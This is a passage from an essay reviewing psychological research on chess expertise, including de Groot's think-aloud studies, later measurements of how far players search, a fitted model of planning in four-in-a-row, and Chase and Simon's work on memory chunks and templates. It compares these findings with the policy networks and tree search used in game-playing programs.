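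Kahneman's example of expert intuition is the proverbial chess master who walks past a game and announces "white mates in three" without slowing down. The sequence is five plies long, three by White and two by Black. The master may have recognized the position and remembered that it leads to mate, or may have run through the moves very quickly. Kahneman calls this intuitive because it is fast and effortless, which leaves both possibilities open.

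Practice could make the steps of a procedure automatic or replace them with remembered answers. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe how learners begin with slow, conscious instructions, such as checking the blind spot before changing lanes, and eventually carry them out without thinking. The experienced driver still checks the blind spot, whereas someone who has learned multiplication remembers the answer instead of working through the steps. A chess player's years of analysis might leave behind remembered judgments, a faster way of running through lines, or some of each, and so might a network's training on millions of searches.

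Researchers have found look-ahead even where experts decide quickly. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes Gary Klein's research on commanders of firefighting companies, who act under severe time pressure. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though Klein's team had expected them to compare two. That option came to mind because the situation resembled others they knew. They then imagined carrying it out, modified it if they foresaw a problem, and moved on to the next most plausible option if they couldn't fix it. The first idea was intuitive, but the commanders also mentally simulated the plan before deciding.

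### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, who studied chess players with William Chase in the 1970s, gave the best-known account of how such first ideas arise. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. In 1992 he wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Kahneman and Klein both endorse this definition, although Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of expert intuition and Kahneman much of his studying its failures. They value it because it removes the mystery from intuition. A nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as a child who recognizes a dog, and both may be unable to list the cues they used.

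A policy network fits this outline well. The position supplies the cues, training has stored information in the parameters, and the network outputs a set of plausible moves. But Simon's definition doesn't specify what counts as a cue. In the earlier queen sacrifice, the cue might be the knight on h6 or the mate that the knight could later give on f7. So a network could "recognize" a winning move partly by looking ahead.

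Human intuition also has sources that expert iteration lacks. Anthony and colleagues attribute improvements in intuition to repeated deep study, but Evans cites experiments in which people learn to predict or control a complex system without learning any rule they could state. Some of a chess player's intuition may likewise come from exposure to many games without deliberate analysis. In the Hex program, by contrast, every target for the policy network came from a search.

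### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. First, the environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues. Burning buildings usually show signs before they collapse, whereas public information does little to predict the price of a single stock. Second, the expert must have had enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn the cues. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because a mistaken intuition can feel just like a sound one.

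Chess meets the first condition about as well as any human activity. Its rules never change, and both players can see the whole position. Kahneman and Klein say that its uncertainty comes from the enormous number of possible developments, and that a master will not meet genuinely new challenges. However, Evans and Stanovich describe an environment as hostile to intuition if other people can work out which cues someone relies on and exploit them. A chess opponent has an incentive to do this, and can set a trap by steering towards a position in which the natural move loses, so intuition can fail even in a regular environment.

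Chess players also get plenty of practice. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate of 10,000 hours to become a master, while Larrick and Feiler report that some players have become grandmasters after only 3,000. They add that people stop improving if their practice no longer challenges them. Feedback is less straightforward. A game has a clear result, but it comes after dozens of moves and doesn't show which were mistakes. To get clear feedback on a particular move, a player has to analyse it afterwards, alone or with a coach or computer.

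Self-play training meets the first condition for the same reasons chess does, and it provides far more practice. A person who studied one position a minute for 10,000 hours would cover 600,000 positions, less than a tenth of the 7.4 million that Anthony and colleagues collected in the last stage of their main training run. The feedback is also more specific, because the search assesses each position separately. But the feedback is only as good as the search, which is weak at first.

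Learning from one's own games has another problem. Kahneman and Klein describe "wicked" environments, in which people learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and confirmed his own predictions. A network that plays only itself can have a milder form of this problem. The search helps to weed out tricks that work only against the network itself, but the network still gets little practice in positions it tends to avoid.

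Self-play mostly satisfies both conditions, so a trained network's first choice should usually be good, with more errors in unusual positions. But the conditions concern accuracy, and a network could satisfy them equally well with or without look-ahead.

### Is tree search like human deliberation?

The comparison between System 2 and tree search also has problems, although the two are similar in some ways. Both involve trying out imaginary moves while keeping them separate from the real position, which is one of Evans and Stanovich's two defining features of System 2. Monte Carlo tree search is also serial in a sense, because the results of earlier trials determine where later ones go.

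The other defining feature is dependence on working memory, which the program's search does not share. Anthony and colleagues ran 10,000 trials for each move in 0.3 seconds. A person who took one second to imagine each line would need two hours and 47 minutes for the same number, and would have forgotten most of the early ones well before finishing. The program keeps all its results and doesn't need to ration its trials, so it can try even the least promising moves. Klein's fire commanders stopped at the first plan that seemed likely to work, while the search compares all the available moves and picks the one with the most trials.

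A player's intuition, so far as it comes from study, reflects a fairly small number of lines that the player could follow and remember. The Hex network learned to predict how 10,000 trials would divide among the moves, which no person could work out by deliberation. Both may be stored results of slow analysis, but the analyses differ so much that the resulting judgments may well depend on different features of a position.

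Plaat still teaches the parallel in a version of his textbook dated October 2026, although its preface dates from 2020. His multiplication example explains the training better than the trained network, which may have learned some of the steps as well as the answers. Plaat also writes that the search function in a chess program simulates the look-ahead that many players do in their heads. This is right about the purpose of search but shows little about how closely the two processes resemble each other. His account of the history gives a stronger reason for the comparison. Older programs were designed to examine every move, and Monte Carlo tree search did much better at Go while deliberately skipping some. People also have to be selective, because they can examine so few lines.

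## Spoken reports and fitted models of how far players look ahead

Adriaan de Groot, a psychology student in Amsterdam and an international chess player, began asking chess players to think aloud in 1938. In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1965), the English edition of his 1946 dissertation, he reported that the masters chose better moves than the others but did not calculate deeper. A person can examine only a few lines before choosing a move, and de Groot had expected the best players to examine more lines or follow them further.

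### De Groot's experiment

Each player saw an unfamiliar position from a real game and had to choose a move as if in a tournament, while saying aloud whatever came to mind. An experimenter took notes by hand. The players included six grandmasters, two of whom, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, had held the world title. The group also included several masters, two women's champions of the Netherlands, five experts (the class just below master) and five weaker club players.

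Nineteen people worked on position A, which came from one of de Groot's own games. White has 56 legal moves, and the best is to capture a knight on d5 with a bishop. Many of the weaker players never mentioned this move, apparently because it gives up a strong attacking piece. If Black retakes with the other knight, two more captures on d5 leave a Black bishop undefended and White wins it. Black therefore has to retake with a pawn, which leaves two Black pieces badly placed. White can then force a win, but the winning lines are long and hard to find. The grandmasters didn't need them to choose the move, because they could see that White would stand better.

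De Groot divided the spoken reports into phases. Players first noted threats, weaknesses and a few possible moves without calculating much. They then made a series of short analyses, each time following a move for a few plies, returning to the original position, and either following the same move further or trying another. De Groot called this progressive deepening. Between analyses, players summed up what they had found and looked for new ideas. Before deciding, some compared their preferred move with the alternatives.

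One club player considered an exchange of knights three times in a row, tried a pawn move and a rook move, and then went back to the exchange. He next looked at moving a bishop to h6, returned to the pawn move, and considered the bishop move twice more before playing it after 16 minutes. In all, he made ten analyses of only four moves. This was fairly typical. Players took about a quarter of an hour per decision on average, and they considered four or five different first moves but began about nine separate analyses. Monte Carlo tree search also keeps returning to the moves that look best, but it does so thousands of times.

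### Grandmasters and experts

De Groot compared five grandmasters with the five experts on position A. These are the averages:

| | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken (minutes) | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Moves mentioned, for both sides | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Moves mentioned per minute | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Deepest line (plies) | 6.8 | 6.6 |

The two groups searched in much the same way but chose very different moves. De Groot judged that four of the five grandmasters would almost certainly have won the game after the move they chose, while all five experts missed the chance to win. The grandmaster Paul Keres took six minutes and looked no more than five plies ahead. One expert took 22 minutes, followed a line for ten plies and still chose a much weaker move. De Groot concluded that the grandmasters understood almost at once what mattered in the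 position, so the lines they calculated were more relevant.

De Groot compared two groups of strong players. Players in the experts' class are about 600 Elo points above an average player, according to Chassy and Gobet (2011) in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*. Yet later authors have often cited de Groot as if he had found no difference between experts and novices, as Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet pointed out in 2008. Even specialists can summarize the result misleadingly, as Gobet (1998) does in *Chess Players’ Thinking Revisited* when he writes that "players of various levels of skill do not differ" in the overall structure of their thinking. De Groot did report differences among weaker players. On position A, the club players and women's champions took more than 20 minutes on average, compared with less than ten for the grandmasters, and they needed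 longer to orient themselves.

The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that the study was too small to detect a difference in depth even between grandmasters and experts, and the figures support him. The ten players' deepest lines ranged from three plies to ten. With so much variation among so few players, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between the two averages is about four plies in either direction, so grandmasters in general might search a good deal deeper without this experiment showing it. Several of the experts searched as deeply as a grandmaster and still missed the right move. This shows that searching that deeply does not guarantee finding the move, but not that search was unimportant to the grandmasters.

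### Larger samples and harder positions

In 1981, Neil Charness tested a wider range of players, rated from 1284 to 2004, and found that the average depth of their lines rose by about half a ply for every 200 Elo points. He suggested that depth might stop increasing at higher levels, which would reconcile his result with de Groot's.

Gobet gave position A to 48 Swiss players in four groups of 12, which were, from weakest to strongest, class B (rated 1600 to 1800), class A, experts and masters (rated up to 2450). The average depth of their lines was 2.9 plies in class B, 3.7 in class A, 4.6 among the experts and 5.0 among the masters. Depth rose by about 0.6 ply per 200 rating points, close to Charness's figure, although only the difference between masters and class B was statistically reliable.

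Masters and experts examined an average of 58 positions, class A players 57 and class B players 34, but these differences could be due to chance. A class A player searched the longest line, 23 plies, while no master went beyond 14. Gobet suggests that this player did not know when to stop, because he couldn't judge the positions he was reaching until only a simple endgame was left.

The masters differed more clearly in how selective they were. They considered an average of 3.2 first moves, compared with 6.5 for class A players, and took about one minute to orient themselves, compared with four for class B players. They were also more likely to return immediately to the move they had just analysed, while class A players jumped between moves.

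Gobet also asked how much of the players' success search could explain. Their ratings accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in the quality of the moves they chose, and still accounted for 17.6 per cent after he controlled for the depth of search and the number of positions. Recognition is a plausible explanation for the remainder, but the experiment did not measure it, and some of the remainder may reflect search that players did not put into words.

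Position A is also a poor test of deep search. Gobet notes that someone who can judge the resulting positions correctly never has to look more than nine plies ahead. Campitelli (*Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise*, 2003) therefore chose harder positions and gave players 30 minutes for each. One was de Groot's position C, a complicated middlegame. The others were an endgame study and a position from a 1984 game, and Campitelli told the players that each of these had a single solution. He tested a grandmaster rated 2550, an international master rated 2500, an expert rated about 2100 and a class B player rated 1750. The table gives the average depth of their lines, then the number of positions they examined, counting repeats.

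| | Grandmaster | International master | Expert | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position C | 4.8 plies; 310 | 7.3 plies; 374 | 4.6 plies; 144 | 3.0 plies; 90 |
| Endgame study | 8.5 plies; 313 | 7.9 plies; 385 | 10.2 plies; 186 | 2.7 plies; 86 |
| 1984 game | 19.0 plies; 487 | 16.3 plies; 456 | 7.2 plies; 128 | no data |

In the position from 1984, the grandmaster followed one line for 39 plies, far deeper than anything in de Groot's results for position A. This shows that a strong player can look this far ahead when a position requires it.

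Campitelli calculated that average depth rose by 2.4 plies for every 200 points, four times Gobet's figure. That estimate looks too high because it uses an average of 13.8 plies for the grandmaster, whose three results in the table average 10.8. Using 10.8 would reduce the increase to about 2.0 plies. The calculation also averages the class B player's results over two positions and everyone else's over three, and the masters looked furthest ahead in the position missing for the class B player. In the two positions with results for all four players, the grandmaster averaged 6.7 plies, the international master 7.6 and the expert 7.4, while the class B player averaged only 2.8.

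The number of positions examined is better evidence of a difference in skill. On every problem, the grandmaster and the international master examined between 1.7 and 3.8 times as many positions as the expert, who examined more than the class B player. But there was only one player at each level, so some of the difference may reflect personal habits.

Campitelli's players also searched much more on position C than de Groot's had. Euwe, a former world champion, had spent seven minutes on it and examined 25 positions, fewer than Campitelli's class B player did. Campitelli's grandmaster and international master both used the full half-hour. De Groot's own account helps explain the difference. He says the grandmasters did not find the task challenging enough to concentrate on it for more than five or ten minutes. At the end of one session Alekhine named the move he would play "in case of time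 pressure", which implies that he would have worked harder in a serious game. But some of the weaker players felt they were taking an examination. De Groot's experiment may therefore have understated how much more the best players could search than the weaker ones.

In *Adaptive expert decision making*, Campitelli and Gobet (2004) concluded that earlier research had "vastly underestimated" how much experts can search. Some of their figures for strong masters were about ten times those in previous studies. They argue that players rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when a position is hard and they have time. This would help to explain a 1990 result that seems to conflict with theirs. Pertti Saariluoma gave players tactical positions with a ten-minute limit. Masters rated about 2200 examined 52 positions on average, while the international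 master and grandmaster examined only 23.

In *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011), Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's experiment with 22 players and two positions. The 11 grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the experts and class A players, and both groups searched much faster than players in earlier studies. Connors and colleagues still think their results support de Groot's overall conclusions and fit theories based on recognition. But the stronger players' speed is not enough to choose between recognition and search, because, as Gobet points out, theories based on search also predict that strong players will generate moves faster.

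The studies agree more than their headline findings suggest. Players well below expert level search less deeply than strong players. Strong players differ little in search depth on positions that a good judge can settle quickly, but they can differ greatly on positions that require long calculation. De Groot tested strong players on a position of the easier type, and many of them were not trying very hard.

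### How recognition can both extend and shorten a search

Holding took differences in search depth as evidence against recognition-based theories. Gobet disagrees because, in his account, recognition affects search in two opposite ways.

Pattern recognition can make search easier. A player who recognizes a familiar group of pieces may immediately think of a move that often works there, or of a whole sequence of moves. The player can then get several plies into a line with little effort and has more time to search further. Saariluoma found some evidence that masters store sequences in this way. In positions with two routes to checkmate, they usually chose the familiar one, even though the other was shorter.

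Recognition can also make further search unnecessary. Suppose a line leads to a won endgame for White after nine plies. A player who can judge only simple endgames has to follow it to the end. Someone who recognizes after five plies that White is winning can stop there, and both will choose the same move. A strong player's lines may therefore be short because the player stops as soon as they can tell who is winning.

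In 1997 Gobet built a computer model called SEARCH to work out how these effects combine. It draws on CHREST, a program that simulates how chess players learn and store chunks, familiar groups of pieces recognized as single units. In the model, average search depth is a power function of the number of chunks in memory, rising quickly at first and then more and more slowly. This would explain why Charness found a clear increase among weaker players while de Groot found almost none at the top. Gobet took some of the model's settings from CHREST or from experiments but had to choose others arbitrarily. The model shows that the explanation can work, but not that it is correct.

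In Campitelli's data, depth rose almost linearly with rating rather than levelling off as Gobet expected. However, four players are too few to establish the shape of the curve, and the averaging problem affects this comparison too.

Gobet also suggests why Saariluoma's grandmaster searched less than the masters. Players may learn which moves go with a pattern before they learn to evaluate it, because good moves are more concrete and evaluations are more uncertain. As they improved, they would at first search deeper and later need to search less. But the masters searched deepest in Gobet's own study, so he has to assume that they were not yet strong enough to have reached the stage where search declines. Because this explanation allows for both more and less search, it is hard to refute unless someone measures the two effects separately.

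In a chess program, the policy network similarly makes search easier, and the value network makes some of it unnecessary. But better networks usually lead to better play from the same amount of search, rather than to less search. AlphaGo Zero ran the same number of trials for every move in its training games, even the obvious ones, whereas a person who recognizes the answer can play it without searching.

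### What players leave unsaid

All the human figures so far count moves that players mentioned, and players don't mention everything they think of. The grandmaster Salo Flohr had great difficulty putting his thoughts into words and kept falling silent. Alekhine spoke easily but gave little more than a summary. Nico Cortlever, a Dutch master who took part in more of the experiments than anyone else, felt that speaking slowed his thinking a lot but otherwise hardly disturbed it. Euwe, who thought in an unusually orderly way, had the least trouble.

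De Groot's theory required a pause for summing up between certain analyses, so he assumed that such pauses had occurred in many places where the notes contained no direct sign of them. The first few seconds are especially hard to study from spoken reports, because a player may have noticed the main features of a position, and perhaps a good move, before starting to speak.

These omissions matter most for the comparison with networks. Keres ended his short report on position A by saying that White would win after the bishop takes the knight. As with Kahneman's master who announces a mate in passing, this could be recognition or very fast calculation. De Groot attributed judgments like this to intuition built up through experience, but we cannot tell from the notes which it was. Players may look further ahead than they describe, so a short spoken line is only weak evidence that the player looked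 ahead very little.

### A fitted model of planning in four-in-a-row

Researchers can avoid this problem by working backwards from the moves people choose. They write a program that plays by searching, adjust it until its moves resemble a particular person's, and then measure how far ahead it searches. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, did this with a simpler game than chess. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible positions in which play can continue, which leaves plenty of room for planning.

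The program evaluates a position by adding up simple patterns. It counts pairs of adjacent pieces, pairs with a gap, threes and fours in a row, and also considers how close the pieces are to the centre. From Black's point of view, the value of a position *s* is

V(s) = centre(s) + c_B·Σᵢ wᵢ·Bᵢ(s) − c_W·Σᵢ wᵢ·Wᵢ(s) + noise

Here Bᵢ and Wᵢ are the numbers of Black and White patterns of type *i*, and wᵢ is the weight of that type. The constants c_B and c_W let a pattern count differently for the player to move, because that player can win immediately with three in a row, while the opponent's three can still be blocked. The noise makes the program's evaluations vary, as a person's judgments do.

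To choose a move, the program goes through these steps:

1. Occasionally it makes a random move, to allow for lapses. Otherwise it continues.
2. It ignores some patterns at random for the whole of this decision, as if the player had overlooked them.
3. It finds the end of the current principal variation, the line that looks best for both sides so far, and evaluates every possible next move from there. It discards moves that look much worse than the best one and passes the new values back up the tree by minimax.
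4. It stops with a fixed probability, and otherwise repeats step 3. A stopping probability of 0.02, for example, would give an average of 50 rounds unless the program settled the result of the game first.
5. It plays the move with the highest value.

The program has ten adjustable numbers, including the weights, the chance of overlooking a pattern and the stopping probability. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted them separately to each participant's moves, which took about an hour per person on a computing cluster. They then measured planning depth as the average length of the fitted program's principal variation over a standard set of 5,482 positions.

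In games between 40 people, the model predicted 40.8 per cent of the moves not used to fit it, much better than chance. Removing the tree search or the overlooked patterns made its predictions worse. Thirty observers watched short sequences of moves made either by people or by the model, and could tell which was which only 55.4 per cent of the time.

Stronger evidence comes from data that the researchers did not use to fit the model. People generally took longer to move in positions where the model needed a longer search. The average correlation between predicted and actual response times was 0.35, so the model explained roughly an eighth of the variation in a typical person's times. In another experiment, the researchers tracked ten players' eye movements. The squares that the fitted model visited in its search were similar to those the players looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54.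 Squares up to seven plies ahead on the model's principal variation helped to predict where players looked, although those in the nearest plies mattered most.

This is good evidence that people were considering future moves. It is weaker evidence of how far ahead they looked, because a square that matters several plies later is often part of a visible threat now, and a player might look at it for that reason.

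### Where the improvement came from

Thirty people then played against computer opponents over five sessions, and their average playing strength rose by 90 ± 26 Elo points. By the rating formula, a player 90 points stronger than an opponent can expect to score about 63 per cent. Van Opheusden and colleagues used the fitted models to divide the gain into parts:

| Source of the gain | Elo points |
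|---|---|
| Deeper planning | 36 ± 11 |
| Fewer overlooked patterns | 46 ± 12 |
| Quality of evaluation | −6.6 ± 3.5 |

The parts add up to about 75 points, leaving about 15 unexplained, which is well within the margin of error. Planning depth increased by about one ply between the first session and the last. Participants also played slightly faster in the later sessions, so they weren't planning further just by taking more time.

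The largest part of the gain came from attention. Beginners often failed to notice that they could complete four in a row, or that their opponent was about to, but these mistakes became less common with practice. In the laboratory, the quality of evaluation, meaning how closely the quick pattern count agreed with the true outcome under perfect play, did not improve.

Evaluation did improve among people who played a version of the game on their phones, in an app made by a company called Peak. The researchers analysed 1,000 randomly chosen users who had played at least 100 games. These users also gained about 90 points between their first 20 games and games 81 to 100, planned deeper and overlooked fewer patterns. But their evaluations started out worse, and their quick judgments correlated at 0.48 with the true outcomes, against 0.53 for the laboratory participants in their first session. After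 100 games they had reached about the level where the laboratory group began. The laboratory result therefore doesn't show that practice leaves evaluation unchanged, because those participants may have had little left to learn about such simple patterns.

The increase in depth with skill is better established than the exact depths. The model estimated that most people looked four to six plies ahead, more than they usually reported and more than earlier studies had found. Van Opheusden and colleagues say this may be too high because the program stops at random, so it often keeps searching after its choice has settled, which people tend not to do. A version that stopped once its decision was unlikely to change gave lower depths, but these still increased with skill. Depth also increased with skill in all 22 alternative models for which they could measure it.

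In a separate experiment, giving players more time per move increased their estimated depth, as expected if the estimate measures calculation. But their play did not improve, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

The researchers suggest that recognition and planning improve together. Experienced players were better at reconstructing the important patterns from memory, and grasping these patterns more clearly may let them evaluate more positions in the same time. This is close to one half of Gobet's explanation, that recognition makes further search easier. The other half is that reliable evaluation makes further search unnecessary, which would be hard to see in people whose evaluations were not yet improving.

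### From beginners to masters

The laboratory participants had played for only about three and a half hours by the end of the fifth session. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, describes the game as relatively simple. Both facts limit how far the results apply to a chess master with thousands of hours of practice.

Beginners can improve a great deal by no longer overlooking immediate wins and threats. Masters make such mistakes much less often, so they have to improve in other ways. Chess also has many important features that people learn only through long experience or teaching. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect better evaluation to matter more in chess, though they call this speculation. The increase in search depth among beginners also doesn't show whether depth keeps increasing among the strongest players, levels off as Charness suggested, or decreases as it did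 in Saariluoma's experiment.

The results of fitting such a model to chess masters would also be harder to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out that people use patterns the model lacks. If a player learned to recognize one of these as winning, the fitted search depth might increase even if the player searched no deeper. In four-in-a-row they found no sign that this had distorted their main result. But chess masters know a vast number of patterns, many of which stand for whole sequences of moves. Someone who knew the queen sacrifice on g8 by heart could play it without calculating, while a model without that pattern would have to search three plies to find the same move.

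## Memory experiments and the theory of chunks

The evidence that chess masters know a vast number of patterns comes mainly from memory tests. De Groot devised the standard test while studying how players choose moves. He showed players a position from a master game they didn't know, took it away after a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. Gobet (1998) reports in *Expert Memory* that the grandmaster in this experiment got 93 per cent of the pieces right on average, while the weakest player barely managed half. In a 22-piece example given in *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009), Euwe placed all the pieces correctly, de Groot himself 21, an expert 16 and an average player nine.

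### Chase and Simon's experiment

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested whether strong players recall positions well simply because they have good memories. They also tried to find out what a master sees in the few seconds spent looking at a position. Their three participants were a master, a class A player (two classes below master) and a beginner. In the recall task, each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. After an imperfect attempt at a real position, the player cleared the board, looked for another five seconds and started again. In the copying task, the original stayed beside the empty board, and the player could look at it at any time. Chase and Simon filmed both tasks and timed the placement of each piece to a tenth of a second.

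Most of the positions came from games between good players. For the rest, Chase and Simon put the pieces of a real position on random squares. The table gives the average number of pieces each player placed correctly after the first look. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996), Gobet and Simon later estimated the figures for random boards from the published graph.

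| | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle games (24 to 26 pieces) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Endgames (12 to 15 pieces) | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random middle games | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The master remembered twice as much of a real middle game as the class A player and four times as much as the beginner. On random boards, all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and the master had no advantage, so a better general memory can't explain his results. He was also no faster at learning what he had missed. Each further look added about four pieces to his total and five or six to those of the other two, who had more left to learn.

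Sixteen pieces is about 62 per cent of those on the board, well below the score of de Groot's grandmaster. Chase and Simon suspected that their choice of positions had lowered the scores, since some came from the middle of an exchange and the master complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of them. They tried nine quieter positions from a book of chess puzzles, and the scores rose to 81 per cent for the master and 49 and 33 per cent for the other two players. The master recognized four of the nine from games he knew, always within a second. But he scored 83 per cent on those four and 79 per cent on the other five, so remembering a particular game hardly helped him.

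### Why a two-second pause marks a chunk

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller estimated that short-term memory holds only about seven items. Someone who remembers 20 pieces after one look must therefore be storing them in groups. Chase and Simon timed players as they placed the pieces to find out where one group ended and the next began.

Chase and Simon started with the copying task, assuming that a player picks up one group of pieces per glance. Pieces that a player placed after the same glance usually followed each other within two seconds. When the player glanced at the board again between two pieces, the gap was longer, about three seconds on average. Two pieces placed after the same glance also tended to be related: one defended the other, they stood on neighbouring squares, or they were of the same colour and type. Pairs separated by a new glance had these relations not much more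 often than two pieces picked at random.

In the recall task, which has no glances, the pauses between pieces showed the same pattern. The relations between pieces placed less than two seconds apart closely matched those within a glance, with a correlation of 0.89. After longer pauses, the relations were much closer to chance. Chase and Simon therefore took a two-second pause to mark the boundary between two chunks.

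Over three-quarters of the master's chunks were common patterns (pawn chains, castled kings with their pawns, or clusters of pieces of one colour). His first chunk in a middle game contained 3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. If everyone has the same short-term memory capacity, the master should have recalled larger chunks but not more of them, yet he recalled 7.7 per position, compared with 5.7 for the class A player and 5.3 for the beginner. Chase and Simon suggested that he might link chunks into larger structures, or might work out where some of the remaining pieces ought to be.

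Guessing complicates these results. De Groot found that people can get more than 44 per cent of a position right just by putting pieces where master games usually have them. The random boards do not control for this, because such guesses fail there too. However, the Dutch psychologist Riekent Jongman found that strong players were no better than weak ones at guessing from these frequencies. Guessing may therefore raise everyone's score, but it probably doesn't explain the gap between strong and weak players.

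### From chunks to moves

To connect memory for positions with skill at playing them, Chase and Simon proposed in another 1973 work, *The Mind's Eye in Chess*, that each chunk is also the condition of a rule: if this pattern is on the board, consider this move. The player imagines making the move and recognizes chunks in the resulting position, which suggest further moves, "and the search continues".

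According to chunk theory, masters do look ahead when they play. Recognition guides the whole calculation by suggesting moves worth examining, much as a policy network guides a tree search.

The memory experiments test only the first part of this theory, that strong players have a large store of patterns. A person could know where the pieces usually stand without knowing what to do with them. Gobet describes a 1995 experiment in which Trevor Robbins and colleagues gave players a second task that occupied their visual and spatial memory. The second task cut their recall of positions by more than two-thirds, but their performance at choosing moves by only about a third. The two scores are on different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the skills overlap without being the same.

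### Where the figure of 50,000 comes from

Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program in 1973 that learned chess patterns and used them to reconstruct positions. The program did better than a class A player but worse than a master. They estimated, by extrapolating from its results, that matching a master would take between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Later authors usually quote 50,000, which is about the number of words an educated adult knows.

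In Holding's view, this estimate of how many chunks a master needs was far too high. A White king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2 looks much like a Black king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. If a single chunk covers both, as well as the same formation elsewhere on the board, a master might need only about 2,500 chunks.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, used mirror images to test whether chunks record where pieces stand on the board. They showed 25 players normal positions, positions in which White and Black had exchanged formations, positions with left and right reversed, and positions with both changes. The attacks and defences stay the same in a reflected position, so chunks that ignore location should work equally well in all four. Reversing left and right reduced recall from 77 to 63 per cent among masters, from 50 to 39 per cent among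 experts and from 35 to 28 per cent among class A players. The average loss was 10.3 percentage points. A version of CHREST that stored every pattern with its exact location lost 11.4 points.

Saariluoma's experiments support the same conclusion. When he swapped two quarters of a board, players remembered the moved pieces even worse than pieces on random boards. They remembered a board almost as well as a real position when he combined quarters from four different games but left each quarter in its usual place.

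The evidence that chunks include location is strong, but the evidence that they include colour is weaker. Exchanging the White and Black formations did not reliably change players' recall, although Gobet and Simon conclude that chunks include colour. Their program, which did store colour, lost only about two points from the same change, so this experiment could hardly have settled whether players store it too. If players ignore colour, the estimated number of chunks might fall by as much as half.

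The number of chunks in a person's memory was inferred from simulations, not counted directly. In the simulations, recall rose with the logarithm of the number of patterns, so each doubling of the patterns added the same number of percentage points. A small error in measuring recall, or in the program's other settings, therefore becomes a large error in the estimated number of patterns. The original range of 10,000 to 100,000 summarizes the evidence better than the single figure.

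### Random boards and larger chunks

Stronger chess players remember random boards slightly better than weaker players do. Chase and Simon's experiment did not show this, and its result became a textbook finding that experts lose their advantage when the material is meaningless. Gobet and Simon's review of random boards collected 13 experiments with viewing times of up to ten seconds, and the strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them, all except Chase and Simon's own. If skill made no difference, the probability of the strongest group winning at least 12 of the 13 would be 0.0017. Few of the individual experiments had found a reliable effect, because the difference is small and most had few participants.

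The advantage on random boards is about one piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with about five pieces on real positions. Gobet and Simon attribute it to familiar patterns that sometimes appear on a random board by chance, since players who know more patterns will recognize more of them. Their simulations behaved this way. Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, later scrambled positions in several ways for 36 players and again found a reliable effect of skill in one condition. This advantage is far too small to support the idea that masters just have better memories.

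Chase and Simon's estimate of chunk size needed a bigger correction. They had tested only one master, who was in his forties and out of practice, and he used real pieces. A hand holds only four or five of them, so he may have paused to pick up more pieces rather than because he had finished a chunk. Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, asked 12 people to do the task with real pieces and on a computer screen. They recalled about as much either way, but the masters' largest chunk averaged 14.8 pieces on the screen and only 7.5 with real pieces. Players recalled fewer than three chunks per position on the screen, whereas with real pieces the average reached 4.8.

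The measured size of a chunk depends partly on how the experiment has players report a position, so the same memory can look like a few large chunks or several small ones. The two-second rule still identifies groups of related pieces, and other methods, such as asking players to circle the groups they see, give broadly similar results.

### Holding's objections and template theory

Holding collected about forty findings that he thought contradicted chunk theory. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) reply to his main points and concede that chunks are larger than the theory had said and that players store positions in long-term memory faster than it allowed.

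The second concession was more serious. Chase and Simon thought that a player who had seen a board for five seconds held it in short-term memory, because learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. Thinking about anything else should then have pushed the position out. In 1976, Charness made players wait 30 seconds before reconstructing a position and gave some of them another task in the meantime, but their recall fell by only six to eight per cent. Finding the best move in a different position also had little effect on recall. When other researchers showed players several boards in quick succession, most strong players remembered about four or five of them reasonably well.

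Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, revised the theory to explain how masters remember several boards at once. When a player meets the same kind of position often enough, a chunk grows into a template. Its core is a fixed arrangement of about a dozen pieces, such as those typical of a particular opening. It also has slots for details that vary, such as the square of one knight or whether a certain pawn has moved. Filling a slot takes about a second or less, compared with eight seconds for learning a new chunk. A master who recognizes the opening recalls most of the board immediately and needs to add only a few details, so remembering five boards means keeping track of only five templates.

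Template theory explains the facts that the older theory could not, but it was designed to do so, and its predictions are therefore better evidence. It puts the capacity of visual short-term memory at three chunks. Gobet and Clarkson's screen results fit that figure, but their results with real pieces fit only on the assumption that the hand breaks up large chunks. In the mirror-image experiment, the theory predicted smaller chunks for reversed positions because they match fewer templates, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

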